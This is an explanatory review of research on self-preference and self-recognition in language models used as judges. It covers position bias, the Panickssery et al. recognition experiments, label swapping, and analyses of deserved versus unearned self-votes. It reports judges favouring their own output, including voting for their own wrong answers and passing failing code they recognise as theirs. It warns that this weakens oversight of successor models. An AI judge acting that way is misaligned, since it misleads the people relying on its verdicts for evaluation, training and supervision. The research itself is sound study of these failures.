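# Self-preference and self-recognition in language models that judge text

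## How language models grade text, and what self-preference means

Language models now grade much of the text that language models write. A model acting as a judge is given a question, one or more answers, and an instruction to score or compare them. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) called this practice "LLM-as-a-judge" (an LLM is a large language model). They proposed it because human graders are slow and expensive, and because older automatic measures, which count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, are nearly useless on open questions that have no single right wording. They tested it on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on subjects ranging from roleplay to mathematics. Excluding ties, GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with human experts on 85% of verdicts, while the experts agreed with one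 another on 81%.

Those percentages make the judge look a little better than it is, because two graders who guess will also agree fairly often. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges and corrected for chance with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. On MT-Bench, 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. On JudgeBench, a set of harder items with objectively correct answers, the same judges varied widely, from 0.271 (Mixtral 8x22B, an open model from 2024) to 0.875 (Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026).

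Judges produce the scores on many benchmarks and leaderboards. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adds quality control and model alignment to these uses. In training, a judge's score can serve as the reward, and the developer adjusts the new model until its text scores higher. Bias is therefore worse in training, where it changes the model itself, than on a leaderboard, where it distorts the model's score. Judges also supervise other models, including new ones whose behaviour nobody has yet had time to review by hand.

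### Two ways of asking

In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two texts and picks one. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, showed the judge a news article and two summaries of it, asked which summary it preferred, and told it to reply with only "1" or "2". A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, so an experimenter can record more than the choice itself. Panickssery and colleagues rescaled the probabilities of the two answer tokens to add up to one. For example, if the model assigns 0.72 to "1", 0.18 to "2" and the remaining 0.10 to other tokens, its preference for the first summary is 0.72 / 0.90, or 0.80.

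In individual scoring, the judge sees one text and rates it, here from 1 to 5. Again, the probabilities give more information than the top answer alone. A model with 0.1 on "3", 0.6 on "4" and 0.3 on "5" gives a weighted rating of 4.2, while its top answer is 4. To compare these ratings with the pairwise scores, Panickssery and colleagues divided the judge's rating of its own text by the sum of its ratings for both texts. If the judge gives the rival summary 3.8, the result is 4.2 / 8.0, or 0.525. This ratio varies little, and even a 5 against a 4 gives only 0.56. A score near one half can therefore hide a gap that a pairwise comparison would show clearly.

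Each format has its costs. Zheng and colleagues point out that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, while individual scores can miss small differences and tend to drift when someone swaps in a different judge. They also tried handing the judge a reference answer. On ten mathematics questions, each shown in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials without a reference and in 3 of 20 with one. (The reference was GPT-4's own answer, worked out beforehand without sight of the candidates.)

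The probability method is less available than it used to be. Norman and colleagues found that most of the providers in their study do not expose token probabilities. With those providers' models, an experimenter has to count verdicts instead and cannot tell a slight preference from certainty.

### Position bias

A judge that picks one of two texts may be influenced by their order in the prompt. This is called position bias, and it was large in early judges. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, then showed a judge the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 kept its verdict in 65.0% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2%, and Claude-v1, Anthropic's model at the time, in 23.8%. In the summary experiments of Panickssery and colleagues, swapping the order reversed GPT-4's choice in 25% of cases and GPT-3.5's in 58%. Llama 2, a small open model from Meta, reversed its choice in 89% of cases,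 so its choices depended mostly on order.

All of those models are history now, and the best current judges do far better. Norman and colleagues measured how far the share of wins for the first-shown text departs from one half when every pair appears in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.002 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.004. But GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, came in at 0.083, and the small open model Qwen 3 8B at 0.192, which means that one of the two positions won about 69% of the time. Being new or coming from a good developer is no guarantee: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.125, some sixty times its larger sibling. (The models that can reason at length before answering had that feature switched off, so their usual behaviour may differ.)

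Judges are less consistent on other tasks. *LLMAdBench* (2026) had eight judges compare chatbot replies that contain advertising, and on average 31.40% of their decisions changed when the order of the replies was swapped. With long documents, *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 contradicted itself on 55.6% of the pairs in one dataset. The direction of the bias also varies. The early judges mostly favoured the first text, but Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the second in *BayesJudge* (2026). Order affected its verdict in 908 comparisons of summaries, and it chose the second-placed text both times in 794 of them and the first-placed text both times in one. Norman and colleagues had found only a mild bias (0.041) in the same model on MT-Bench, so the bias measured on one task is a poor guide to the bias on another.

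Much of this variation probably comes from how hard the pairs are. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) sorted pairs by the gap between the two texts in human ratings and found position bias mostly where the gap was small. That makes sense, since a judge that can't separate two texts by quality falls back on position. This complicates the study of self-preference, where the most important pairs are those with equally good texts.

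The usual remedy for position bias is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the texts, and average the two scores. Suppose a judge gives its own text 0.80 when that text comes first and 0.56 when it comes second, for an average of 0.68. If position has an equally strong effect in both orders, coming first raised the score by 0.12, coming second lowered it by 0.12, and the remaining 0.18 above 0.50 is due to the text itself. A judge influenced only by position might give 0.80 and 0.20, which average to 0.50.

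Zheng and colleagues used a stricter rule, under which a text wins only if the judge prefers it in both orders, and anything else is a tie. The judge in the example prefers the same text in both orders, since 0.80 and 0.56 are both above one half, so that text wins. If the second figure had been 0.44, the average would still favour that text, at 0.62, but the strict rule would record a tie. Studies that use different rules can therefore report different amounts of self-preference from identical behaviour. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) applies the strict rule to GPT-5.1's verdicts and notes as a concern that GPT-5.1 also wrote the answers, a problem that swapping the order does not address.

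Asking the same question again in the same order doesn't help either, because a biased judge can give the same skewed answers each time. Qwen 3 8B, the most position-biased judge that Norman and colleagues tested, was also the most repeatable, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992.

### What counts as self-preference

The 0.68 in the example is not yet evidence of bias, because the judge's own text may have been better. Strictly, self-preference means that a judge favours its own output over other text of equal quality. Until researchers hold quality constant, a score of 0.68 can show at most apparent self-preference.

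To hold quality constant, an experimenter needs a gold label, an outside verdict on which text is better. It can come from a checkable answer (a sum is right or wrong), from people, or from models unrelated to the judge. Chen, Wang and colleagues introduced "gold judgments" in *Beyond the Surface*, arguing that the raw gap between a judge's scores for its own text and for others' text reflects both bias and real differences in quality. Self-preference is unearned when the judge votes for its own text even though that text is worse according to the gold label.

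Panickssery and colleagues had pairs of models judge the same two sets of summaries, which can reveal a problem without any gold label. If one model gives its own summaries a score of 0.68 against the other model's, and the other gives its own 0.60, the scores add up to 1.28. If the two models fully agreed about quality, the scores would add up to 1. The excess means that on some pairs each model preferred its own summary, but we can't tell from it which model was wrong.

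Self-recognition is a model's ability to tell its own output from text by other models or by people. Experimenters measure it with nearly the same prompt they use for self-preference, but ask "which did you write?" instead of "which do you prefer?". In both terms, "self" means only that the same model wrote the text and judged it. Panickssery and colleagues expressly make no claim that the model has any notion of itself. On their definitions, a model can prefer its own text without recognising it.

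In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *llm evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, a contributor imagines one model answering a subjective multiple-choice question and another grading the answer. The grader in effect answers the question again and checks whether the two answers match. Two copies of one model will match more often than two different models will, so the grader gives its copy a better grade without recognising it.

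A judge may also favour output from other models by the same developer or in the same model line, which is called family preference. *Play Favorites* (2025) compared nine judges with human experts on more than 5,000 prompts and answers, and reported both self-preference and family preference in two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a given model. The model reads the text one token at a time and assigns a probability to each token based on the ones before it. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities. For example, if a model gave the tokens of a three-token text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the geometric mean would be 0.25 and the perplexity would be 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step. Low perplexity means the text is familiar to the model. A model's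 own output usually has low perplexity for that model, because the model generated it from tokens to which it gave high probability, but text from other sources can have low perplexity too.

### The first reports

Two papers drew attention to self-preference in 2023. In one of them, Zheng and colleagues called it "self-enhancement bias", a term from social psychology that *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) still uses. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than human judges did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher, while GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. GPT-4 and Claude-v1 also favoured some other models. Zheng and colleagues concluded that their data were too limited and the differences too small to establish a bias. People who cite the 10% and 25% figures tend to leave out this caution.

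In *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators*, Liu, Moosavi and Lin (2023) studied 20 automatic scorers of news summaries, built on older models such as BART, T5 and GPT-2. They gave each scorer summaries written by the same kinds of models and found that scorers tended to rate their own model's summaries highest. The effect was stronger when the scorer and the model that wrote the summary matched in size and training data. It was also stronger when the scorer saw only the source article than when it had a human-written summary to compare with.

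These scorers, however, used the log-probability that the model assigned to the summary, whereas judges in the present sense are asked for an opinion. Averaged over the tokens, this score rises as perplexity falls. Such a scorer favours its own model's output almost by construction. Length was a further confound, because many of the scorers favoured long summaries and some of the models wrote long ones. (Among current judges, Norman and colleagues found almost no preference for length, though with only one style of prompt.) Liu and colleagues checked the scores against human ratings, but had too few rated summaries to determine whether the favoured ones were better.

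Early work observed self-preference without explaining it, and there are now three competing explanations. Panickssery and colleagues proposed that a judge favours its own text because it recognises the text as its own, and supported this by training models to recognise themselves better. A second explanation is that the judge is often either right about its own text or unsure. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, trace most of the measured effect to judges facing questions too hard for them. A third is that a judge favours familiar text, meaning text with low perplexity, no matter who wrote it. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, review the dispute and consider it unresolved.

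Whether recognition or familiarity drives the bias matters when a model judges its successor, because hiding the author might remove a bias caused by recognition but would not remove one caused by familiarity. The older model may have helped train its successor, and *Preference Leakage* (Li et al., 2026) finds that judges favour student models related to them. Panickssery and colleagues had already warned that a judge gives weaker oversight if it scores similar models higher. The concern is greatest when the older model judges its successor's values, the dispositions that decide what it does when aims conflict, because the judge could take familiar wording as a sign of those values.

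## The first view: judges favour their own text because they recognise it

The best case for the recognition view is still the 2024 experiment by Panickssery and colleagues. They wanted to know whether a model prefers its own text because it wrote it or for some other reason. The models they tested (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2) date from 2023, so the numbers are out of date, but later researchers are still extending or challenging the argument.

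### The experiment

Panickssery and colleagues took 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. Each article came with a human-written summary, which was a single sentence in XSUM and a few short highlights in CNN/DailyMail. Each of the three models wrote a summary of every article in the same format. The researchers standardised punctuation and opening capitals and removed bullet points so that formatting would not reveal the author.

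Each model then received its own summary beside one from another source, with no names attached, and answered the preference and authorship questions in separate prompts. According to the authorship prompt, the user had mixed up summaries "written by you" with summaries by others. A score of 0.5 means no preference on the first question and guessing on the second.

GPT-4 picked out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-3.5 barely managed it, with recognition scores of 0.535 on XSUM and 0.481 on CNN/DailyMail, and neither did Llama 2 do much better, with 0.514 and 0.505. All three were best at telling their own text from a person's. Llama 2 could not tell its summaries from those of the two stronger models, and GPT-3.5 had difficulty telling its own from GPT-4's. Surprisingly, GPT-4 was no better at telling its summaries from Llama 2's than from GPT-3.5's,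 although one would expect text from Llama 2, the weaker model, to look less like GPT-4's.

The preference scores followed a similar pattern. GPT-4, which recognised itself best, also favoured itself most, scoring 0.705 on XSUM and 0.912 on CNN/DailyMail. Llama 2 scored about 0.51 on both. GPT-3.5 slightly favoured its own summaries on XSUM (0.582) but slightly favoured summaries by humans and other models on CNN/DailyMail (0.431).

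"Recognised" here means that a model is more likely to claim its own text than other text, which is much weaker than a settled belief about who wrote what. When GPT-4 was shown a single summary and asked whether it had written it, its average probability of answering yes was below 0.2 for every source, including GPT-4, though it was somewhat higher for GPT-4's own summaries than for the others. For GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, the averages were above 0.7 for every source, including people.

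### Training a model to recognise itself

Three models are too few to establish a trend, and they differ in many ways besides recognition. Panickssery and colleagues therefore changed recognition directly by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small set of examples. Each example showed two summaries of one article and identified the one the model had written. They trained on 500 articles from a collection and tested on the other 500. They also fine-tuned versions on only 2 or 10 examples.

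For comparison, they trained further versions on tasks unrelated to authorship: picking the longer summary, the one with more vowels, or the more readable one by a standard formula. They also trained one version to always answer "1" and another to answer at random. The table gives GPT-3.5's scores, with each version tested on the collection it was trained on.

| Training of GPT-3.5 | XSUM: recognition | XSUM: preference | CNN/DailyMail: recognition | CNN/DailyMail: preference |
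|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.535 | 0.582 | 0.481 | 0.431 |
| Recognition, 2 examples | 0.631 | 0.618 | 0.497 | 0.423 |
| Recognition, 10 examples | 0.674 | 0.657 | 0.587 | 0.487 |
| Recognition, 500 articles | 0.896 | 0.898 | 0.959 | 0.970 |
| Length | 0.572 | 0.567 | 0.169 | 0.188 |
| Vowel count | 0.600 | 0.598 | 0.176 | 0.171 |
| Readability | 0.405 | 0.399 | 0.617 | 0.629 |
| Always "1" | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
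| Random answers | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.501 |

GPT-3.5's preference for its own summaries rose from 0.582 to 0.898 on XSUM and from 0.431 to 0.970 on CNN/DailyMail, although nobody had trained it to prefer them. On a plot of preference against recognition, the versions fall close to a straight line. The effect also carried over between the datasets, so the model had learned something that was not specific to one of them. After training on XSUM, it scored 0.738 for recognition and 0.750 for preference on CNN/DailyMail, where the summaries have a different format.

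Panickssery and colleagues report that both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90% accuracy after training on 500 articles. Their detailed results support this for GPT-3.5, which was right about 94% of the time on XSUM and 99% on CNN/DailyMail, excluding pairs where its answer changed with the order. The Llama 2 results are hard to reconcile with the claim. After training and testing on CNN/DailyMail, Llama 2 changed its answer with the order in 92.6% of pairs, and in the rest it was right about as often as wrong. After training on XSUM, it did much better on that dataset by the same count (right in 65.4% of pairs, wrong in 8.4%), but its listed recognition score is 0.454, below chance. The 90% figure may come from another measure. Llama 2's points also scatter more widely around the line. For example, after length training it scored 0.342 for recognition and 0.483 for preference on XSUM.

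The training evidence therefore comes mainly from GPT-3.5, which could hardly recognise its own text before this training. GPT-4, the only model with a real ability to do so, was not trained this way.

### The same link, article by article

A line fitted across models does not show whether recognition and preference go together on particular texts. Panickssery and colleagues therefore compared, across articles, a model's confidence that it wrote a summary with its confidence that it prefers that summary. They used Kendall's tau, a statistic that depends only on rank order. A pair of articles counts as agreeing if both confidences are higher for the same article, and as disagreeing if recognition is higher for one and preference for the other. Tau is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning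 no relation.

Suppose a model's recognition confidences on three articles are 0.55, 0.65 and 0.90, and its preference confidences are 0.60, 0.58 and 0.80. The third article scores highest on both measures, so both pairs that include it have the same order on each measure. The order of the first two articles is reversed between the measures. Tau is therefore (2 − 1) / 3, or 0.33.

For GPT-3.5 on XSUM, tau was 0.41 before fine-tuning and 0.74 after fine-tuning on 500 XSUM articles. If there are no ties, this means that two randomly chosen articles rank in the same order on both measures about 70% of the time before fine-tuning and 87% after. The 0.41 may be more valuable because fine-tuning had not altered the model.

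Two other results make these correlations less impressive. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on CNN/DailyMail raised its recognition score on that dataset from 0.481 to 0.959, but raised tau only from 0.37 to 0.42. If recognition itself linked the two judgments, one would expect tau to rise more as recognition went from absent to nearly perfect. And Llama 2, before any fine-tuning, had a tau of 0.73 on XSUM with a recognition score of 0.514. A model that can't pick out its own text can still favour whatever it claims as its own, so tau can be high without correct recognition, as long as something about the texts pushes both answers the same way. Panickssery and colleagues note that the correlation did not change meaningfully as recognition improved. They make their causal claim about a model's overall ability to recognise its own text, and leave individual texts for later work.

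### From correlation to cause

The causal claim is that being better at recognising its own text makes a model favour that text more. Panickssery and colleagues say that the correlation does not prove this, and that the tools needed to prove it by inspecting a model's internal workings did not yet exist. Instead, they make several attempts to rule out other explanations.

The control tasks are evidence against the possibility that fine-tuning of any kind makes a model favour itself, perhaps by making it more decisive. Training on length lowered GPT-3.5's preference for its own CNN/DailyMail summaries to 0.188, while training on readability raised it to 0.629. The model's preference for its own text rose or fell with its ability to recognise that text.

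The versions that always answer "1" or answer at random add less evidence than they seem to. Both scores are averages over the two orders of the texts, so a model that always picks the first text must get exactly 0.5 on each, which puts it on the line automatically. This result does confirm that the averaging works.

Another possibility is that cause and effect run the other way. A model might write better summaries, prefer them because they are better, and then name the better summary when someone asks which one it wrote. In that case its preference would be deserved and nobody need worry about it. Panickssery and colleagues tested part of this by comparing summaries from the fine-tuned models with summaries from the originals. If training had improved the writing, judges should have preferred the new summaries. On average they leaned slightly the other way, with a score of 0.46 for the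 new ones, and in only 22% of the combinations of judge and dataset did the new summaries score above 0.51. (The average leaves out some training runs that had damaged the models so badly that their summaries consisted of the characters "1" and "2".)

So better writing does not explain why preference rose after training. But the test provides little evidence about the models before training, whose answers to "which did you write?" may still have depended on quality. *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (2024) gives some reason to think they did. In that study, models tried to pick out their own answers to questions that other models had devised. Claude Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 chose its own over Claude Opus's only about 30% of the time. A model with no ability to recognise itself should score 50%. GPT-3.5 scored lower because it regularly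 claimed the stronger model's answer, as it would if it simply picked the answer it thought better. This may also explain why Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 had trouble against stronger models in the summary experiment.

### Swapping the labels

The remaining argument does not depend on any training. Panickssery and colleagues repeated the preference question with each summary's source in brackets after it. The labels were correct in one condition and swapped in the other, so that GPT-4's summary carried the other source's name and vice versa. If a judge favours a text because it identifies the text as its own, swapping the labels should shift its preference to the other text.

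On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both preferred the summary labelled as their own, even when the label was false. GPT-4's preference for the summary it had written was 0.73 with true labels and 0.32 with false ones. GPT-3.5's fell from 0.61 to 0.46.

On CNN/DailyMail the labels made little difference. GPT-4's preference for its own summaries was 0.94 with true labels and 0.89 when they carried another source's name. GPT-3.5's fell from 0.46 to 0.40, so it preferred the other summary either way. Swapping the labels had almost no effect on Llama 2 in either collection (0.82 and 0.83 on XSUM, 0.97 both times on CNN/DailyMail).

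Averaging the scores from the two conditions cancels out the label's effect and leaves the text's. Half the difference between the scores gives the label's effect. For GPT-4 on XSUM, the average is 0.525, so the text had almost no effect, while the label moved the score by about 0.2 in either direction. The text had a much larger effect on CNN/DailyMail, where the average is 0.915 and the label moved the score by only 0.025.

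The recognition view could explain the difference. GPT-4 recognised its own summaries better on CNN/DailyMail (0.747) than on XSUM (0.672), so perhaps it recognised them there despite the false labels. But the same result would follow if GPT-4's CNN/DailyMail summaries were better than the others, or simply closer to the style it prefers. None of these explanations accounts for Llama 2's results. Its preference for its own summaries on XSUM was 0.511 without labels and above 0.8 with them, whether the labels were true or false. If the names in the labels had caused the increase, swapping them should have undone it.

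On XSUM, true labels removed any doubt about who wrote each summary, but they raised GPT-4's preference for its own summaries only from 0.705 to 0.73. If GPT-4 had been favouring its own text because it recognised it, but with some uncertainty, the labels should have raised the preference by more.

The labels also named the sources, so any judge, including GPT-4 itself, could favour "GPT-4's summary" because it associates GPT-4 with good work. Chae and colleagues later avoided this problem by using labels such as "your own selection", and also found that the label changed scores regardless of who the real author was. Still, experiments with labels show only that a judge will act on authorship when told of it. They cannot establish that the judge recognises its own text without a label, which is the situation in which most of the reported self-preference arises.

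### Two readings of the same line

The evidence from the control models most needs a second look. Panickssery and colleagues count the position of these models on the line as support. The models were trained on tasks unrelated to authorship, such as counting vowels, yet wherever this training shifted GPT-3.5's recognition, preference shifted with it. In the most striking case, the version trained on length wrongly attributed the other source's CNN/DailyMail summary to itself most of the time (a recognition score of 0.169) and also preferred that summary (a preference score of 0.188).

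But a model trained on hundreds of examples in which the longer summary is the right answer may keep picking the longer summary whatever question it is given. The prompts for all these tasks share the same opening instructions and layout, require a one-digit answer, and differ mostly in a sentence or two. One habit would then produce both the recognition score and the preference score, without any recognition. The results fit this explanation fairly well. Longer texts usually have more vowels, so a model trained on vowels and a model trained on length should behave alike, and on CNN/DailyMail their scores are almost the same on both questions. In the table, recognition and preference differ by no more than 0.02 in every control version.

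If that is what happened, the recognition-trained versions may have the same problem. A model that has learned to answer with the number of its own summary might do so when asked which summary it prefers, or even which summary mentions a place name. The place-name question would be a useful check because its right answer has nothing to do with authorship, but Panickssery and colleagues did not report a check like this.

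They foresaw part of the problem. If a model recognises its own text by its wordiness, training it to detect wordiness would improve recognition and raise preference along with it. Wordiness would then be how the model recognises its text, rather than a competing explanation for the preference. This reply is fair when a model does use such a cue to identify itself, but it doesn't cover a model whose answers no longer depend on the question.

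Individual scoring gives the best evidence that training on recognition changed how GPT-3.5 values a text. The training may also have taught it a habit of naming the right one of two texts, but that habit has no obvious use when it scores each text separately. Before training, GPT-3.5's rating of its own XSUM summary was 0.528 of the total it gave to that summary and the human one. After training on recognition with 500 XSUM articles, the share was 0.753, so it rated its own summary about three times as high as the human one. The share rose much less, from 0.496 to 0.527, when the other summary was GPT-4's.

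However, the linear relationship between recognition and preference does not hold when summaries are scored individually. Against human summaries, readability training barely changed GPT-3.5's recognition (from 0.581 to 0.609) but raised its preference from 0.528 to 0.617. Vowel training raised recognition more, to 0.653, and preference less, to 0.545. Recognition therefore can't be the only cause of preference in these models, though it may well be one.

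### Was the preference wrong, and was it about the text?

Panickssery and colleagues had no gold label for each pair of summaries, so they could not tell when a judge was wrong to prefer its own. They collected human verdicts on 300 pairs of model-written summaries, with three annotators for each pair. People preferred GPT-4's summary to GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and to Llama 2's 63% of the time, and preferred GPT-3.5's to Llama 2's 58% of the time. GPT-4's preference for its own summaries was therefore partly justified. However, it was stronger than the human preference, and Panickssery and colleagues conclude that it was out of proportion to quality.

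That conclusion is plausible for the averages, but win rates don't show which pairs GPT-4 got wrong. The annotators also never compared a model's summary with a person's, the comparison in which all three models favoured themselves most. GPT-4 may have been biased against the human summaries, or those summaries, which often read like clipped headlines, may have been worse. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the setup in 2026 with a verdict for every pair and a matched comparison, they found no excess self-preference in GPT-4 or GPT-3.5.

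Position bias also makes the results harder to interpret. When the order of the two texts changed, all three models often reversed both their preferences and their answers about which text they had written. On XSUM, the recognition answer changed with the order in 31% of pairs for GPT-4, 58% for GPT-3.5 and 83% for Llama 2. Averaging the two orders removes the lean towards one position, but it can't reveal a preference if the model chose by position alone. Llama 2's preference and recognition scores are both close to 0.5 because it mostly answered by position, so they are weak evidence about which texts it prefers.

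This also affects the line. Training on recognition cut GPT-3.5's order reversals on XSUM from about 58% to under 10% on both questions. When a model stops answering by position, both of its scores can move away from 0.5, so some of the joint rise would appear even if recognition had no influence on preference. This would not account for all of the rise, because among the pairs where the order made no difference, GPT-3.5 preferred its own summary 72% of the time before training and 94% after.

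The paper gives no error bars or significance tests for its main results, and it tests only news summaries. Panickssery and colleagues mention an earlier experiment with ten-sentence fables, in which GPT-3.5 recognised itself better than GPT-4 did and GPT-4 scored below 50%. GPT-4's ability to recognise its own news summaries evidently does not extend to every kind of text.

Some of these gaps have since narrowed. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) used reading-comprehension questions with known answers and looked only at cases where the judge's own answer was wrong. Among five newer models, including DeepSeek-V3 and two versions of Llama 4, choosing one's own wrong answer correlated with recognising it (0.63). Feng was also one of the three people behind the 2024 experiment, but now makes the more modest claim, with Mahbub, that recognition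 "partially" causes self-preference.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied nine open models that judged whether code passed its tests. When the judges recognised failing code as their own, they wrongly passed it 1.88 times as often as failing code from unrelated models. When they did not recognise it, they wrongly passed it only 0.72 times as often. On medical conversations the gap was much smaller, with ratios of 1.01 for text they recognised and 0.78 for text they did not. These are better measurements than anything available in 2024, but they are still correlations. A judge that thinks well of a piece of code may be more likely both to pass it and to claim it as its own.

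### What should happen if the view is right

If recognition causes the bias, hiding authorship should shrink it. The summaries in the main experiment carried no names, so any recognition came from the text, and an experimenter has to change the text to prevent it. Panickssery and colleagues suggested paraphrasing a model's output until the model no longer recognises it, then checking whether the preference also disappears. Mahbub and Feng later ran a test of this kind.

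The view also implies that the bias should be weaker where recognition is harder. All three models recognised their own summaries less well when they saw one at a time instead of two, so individual scoring should produce less self-preference than pairwise comparison. Pombal and colleagues did find much less self-preference in individual scoring, and suggest that this may be because recognition is easier in pairs. The view also predicts that a judge that cannot tell its own text from a rival's should not favour its own when the two are equally good, and that a judge should favour a related model's text only to the extent that it mistakes that text for its own.

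Paraphrasing a summary to hide its author also makes it less like what the judge would have written, and may make it slightly worse. If the judge's preference for it then falls, the cause could be lost recognition, lost familiarity or lost quality. An experimenter has to hold two of these steady to learn anything about the third.

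## The second view: judges are often right, or merely unsure

The second view explains most measured self-preference without assuming that judges recognize their own text. When a judge prefers its own text, either that text is better or the judge can't tell which text is better. It can't tell because a question that was too hard for it to answer is also too hard for it to judge.

### Better writers should prefer their own answers

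News summaries are a poor test of this, because nobody can say for certain which of two summaries is better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used tasks with checkable answers: the 500 mathematics problems of MATH500, 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the factual knowledge test MMLU, and the Python exercises of MBPP+, where code either passes its tests or fails. Eleven open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma lines, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, compared their own answers with those of the same seven rivals. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the error rates describe older models.

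Models that did better at a task also judged answers to it more accurately, with correlations of 0.80 in mathematics, 0.71 on MMLU and 0.90 in code. They also chose their own answers more often, with correlations of 0.80, 0.82 and 0.77 respectively. We would expect this second pattern if stronger models were more biased, but also if they were right more often.

To separate deserved from unearned self-preference, Chen and colleagues looked only at questions where exactly one of the two answers was correct. They counted a judge's vote for its own answer as deserved if that answer was correct and unearned otherwise. For Llama 3.3 70B, the deserved share of these votes was 96.6% in mathematics, 88.8% on MMLU and 81.0% in code. For the small Llama 3.2 3B, it was 51.8%, 33.3% and 53.4%. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) draws on the same distinction between deserved and unearned votes in a study of family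 preference.

However, the deserved share overstates how well strong models judge. Suppose a model has the correct answer on 90 of 100 such questions and votes for itself every time without reading either answer. Its deserved share is 90%, although it has shown no ability to judge. The share therefore depends heavily on the rival. On MMLU, 92.7% of Qwen2.5 72B's votes for itself were deserved when the rival was Llama 3.2 1B, but only 45.0% were when the rival was GPT-4o. In code, the share against GPT-4o was 40.0%. A model that judges its successor will usually face a rival at least as good as itself, so the high averages are weak evidence that its votes for itself would be deserved.

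### Votes for a wrong answer

A more direct test is how often a judge votes for its own answer when that answer is wrong and the rival's is right. In mathematics, Qwen2.5 3B did so in 57.5% of such cases and Qwen2.5 72B in 86.2%. On MMLU, the figures were 53.7% and 73.5%. Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models make fewer mistakes but are more likely to prefer their own answer when it is wrong.

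That pattern is clearest in the Qwen line. In mathematics, the four Llama judges ranged from 29.5% to 39.4% with no consistent relation to size, and in code, Llama 3.3 70B (44.1%) did about the same as Llama 3.2 3B (44.4%). The 86.2% for Qwen2.5 72B is also less reliable than it looks. That judge voted for its own wrong answer every time against five of the seven rivals, but only about half the time against GPT-4o and Mistral Small. The average gives each rival equal weight, however few questions the judge lost to it, and a strong model rarely loses to a weak one. When Roytburg and colleagues reran these comparisons with probabilities instead of counted verdicts, the same judge gave its wrong mathematics answers an average probability of 54.1%, over just 20 cases.

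There is also a selection effect. If a 72-billion-parameter model fails a problem that a one-billion-parameter model solved, something about the problem probably misled it and is likely to mislead it again when it judges the answers. A stronger model's few mistakes may therefore be harder for it to spot than a weaker model's many mistakes are for the weaker model, even if neither is more biased toward its own work.

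In these experiments, judges had to give their verdict in a single token. Chen and colleagues also had some judges write out their reasoning first (chain-of-thought). This cut Qwen2.5 7B's votes for its own wrong mathematics answers from 56.9% to 19.3%. On MMLU, Llama 3.3 70B's votes for its own wrong answers fell only from 73.4% to 68.5%. Perhaps reasoning helps more when the judge can rework the problem than when it has to recall a fact.

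Models that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length mostly did better still. In code, Qwen2.5 32B voted for its own failing answer 50.2% of the time without reasoning and 30.1% with it. The 32B DeepSeek model built on the Qwen2.5 line did so only 5.4% of the time. But this comparison changes the model as well as the amount of reasoning, and because each model judged its own answers, the DeepSeek model was judging a different set of mistakes.

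These figures don't show how the judge would have treated someone else's wrong answer. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025), which studied questions answered with a phrase from a given passage, addressed this by counting self-preference only where a model accepted its own answer and every other judge rejected it. When several judges accept a wrong answer, the reason is more likely to lie in the question than in who wrote the answer. By this strict measure, Llama 3.1 8B showed relatively little self-preference.

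### What a bias score is made of

Roytburg and colleagues start from a piece of arithmetic. Let Acc be the judge's true win rate, meaning the share of comparisons in which the gold label favours its answer. Let U be its average vote for itself in the comparisons it loses, and D its average vote for itself in the comparisons it wins. Its overall vote for itself is then

Acc × D + (1 − Acc) × U.

A perfect judge would vote for itself exactly as often as it deserved to, which is Acc. Subtracting Acc from the overall vote and rearranging gives

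bias = (1 − Acc) × U − Acc × (1 − D).

The first term is the credit the judge gives its own losing answers, and the second is the credit it withholds from its own winning answers.

If a judge wins 70% of its comparisons (Acc = 0.7), with U = 0.5 and D = 0.9, the first term is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and the second is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. The bias is the difference, 0.08, so the judge gives itself 78% of the vote instead of the correct 70%.

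This judge may have no partiality at all, even though it looks biased. It would get a U of 0.5 by choosing at random whenever it had failed the question. If it had been as reliable on the questions it lost as on the ones it won, U would be 0.1 and the bias would be 0.03 − 0.07, or −0.04. Its positive score therefore comes entirely from judging less reliably on questions it could not answer.

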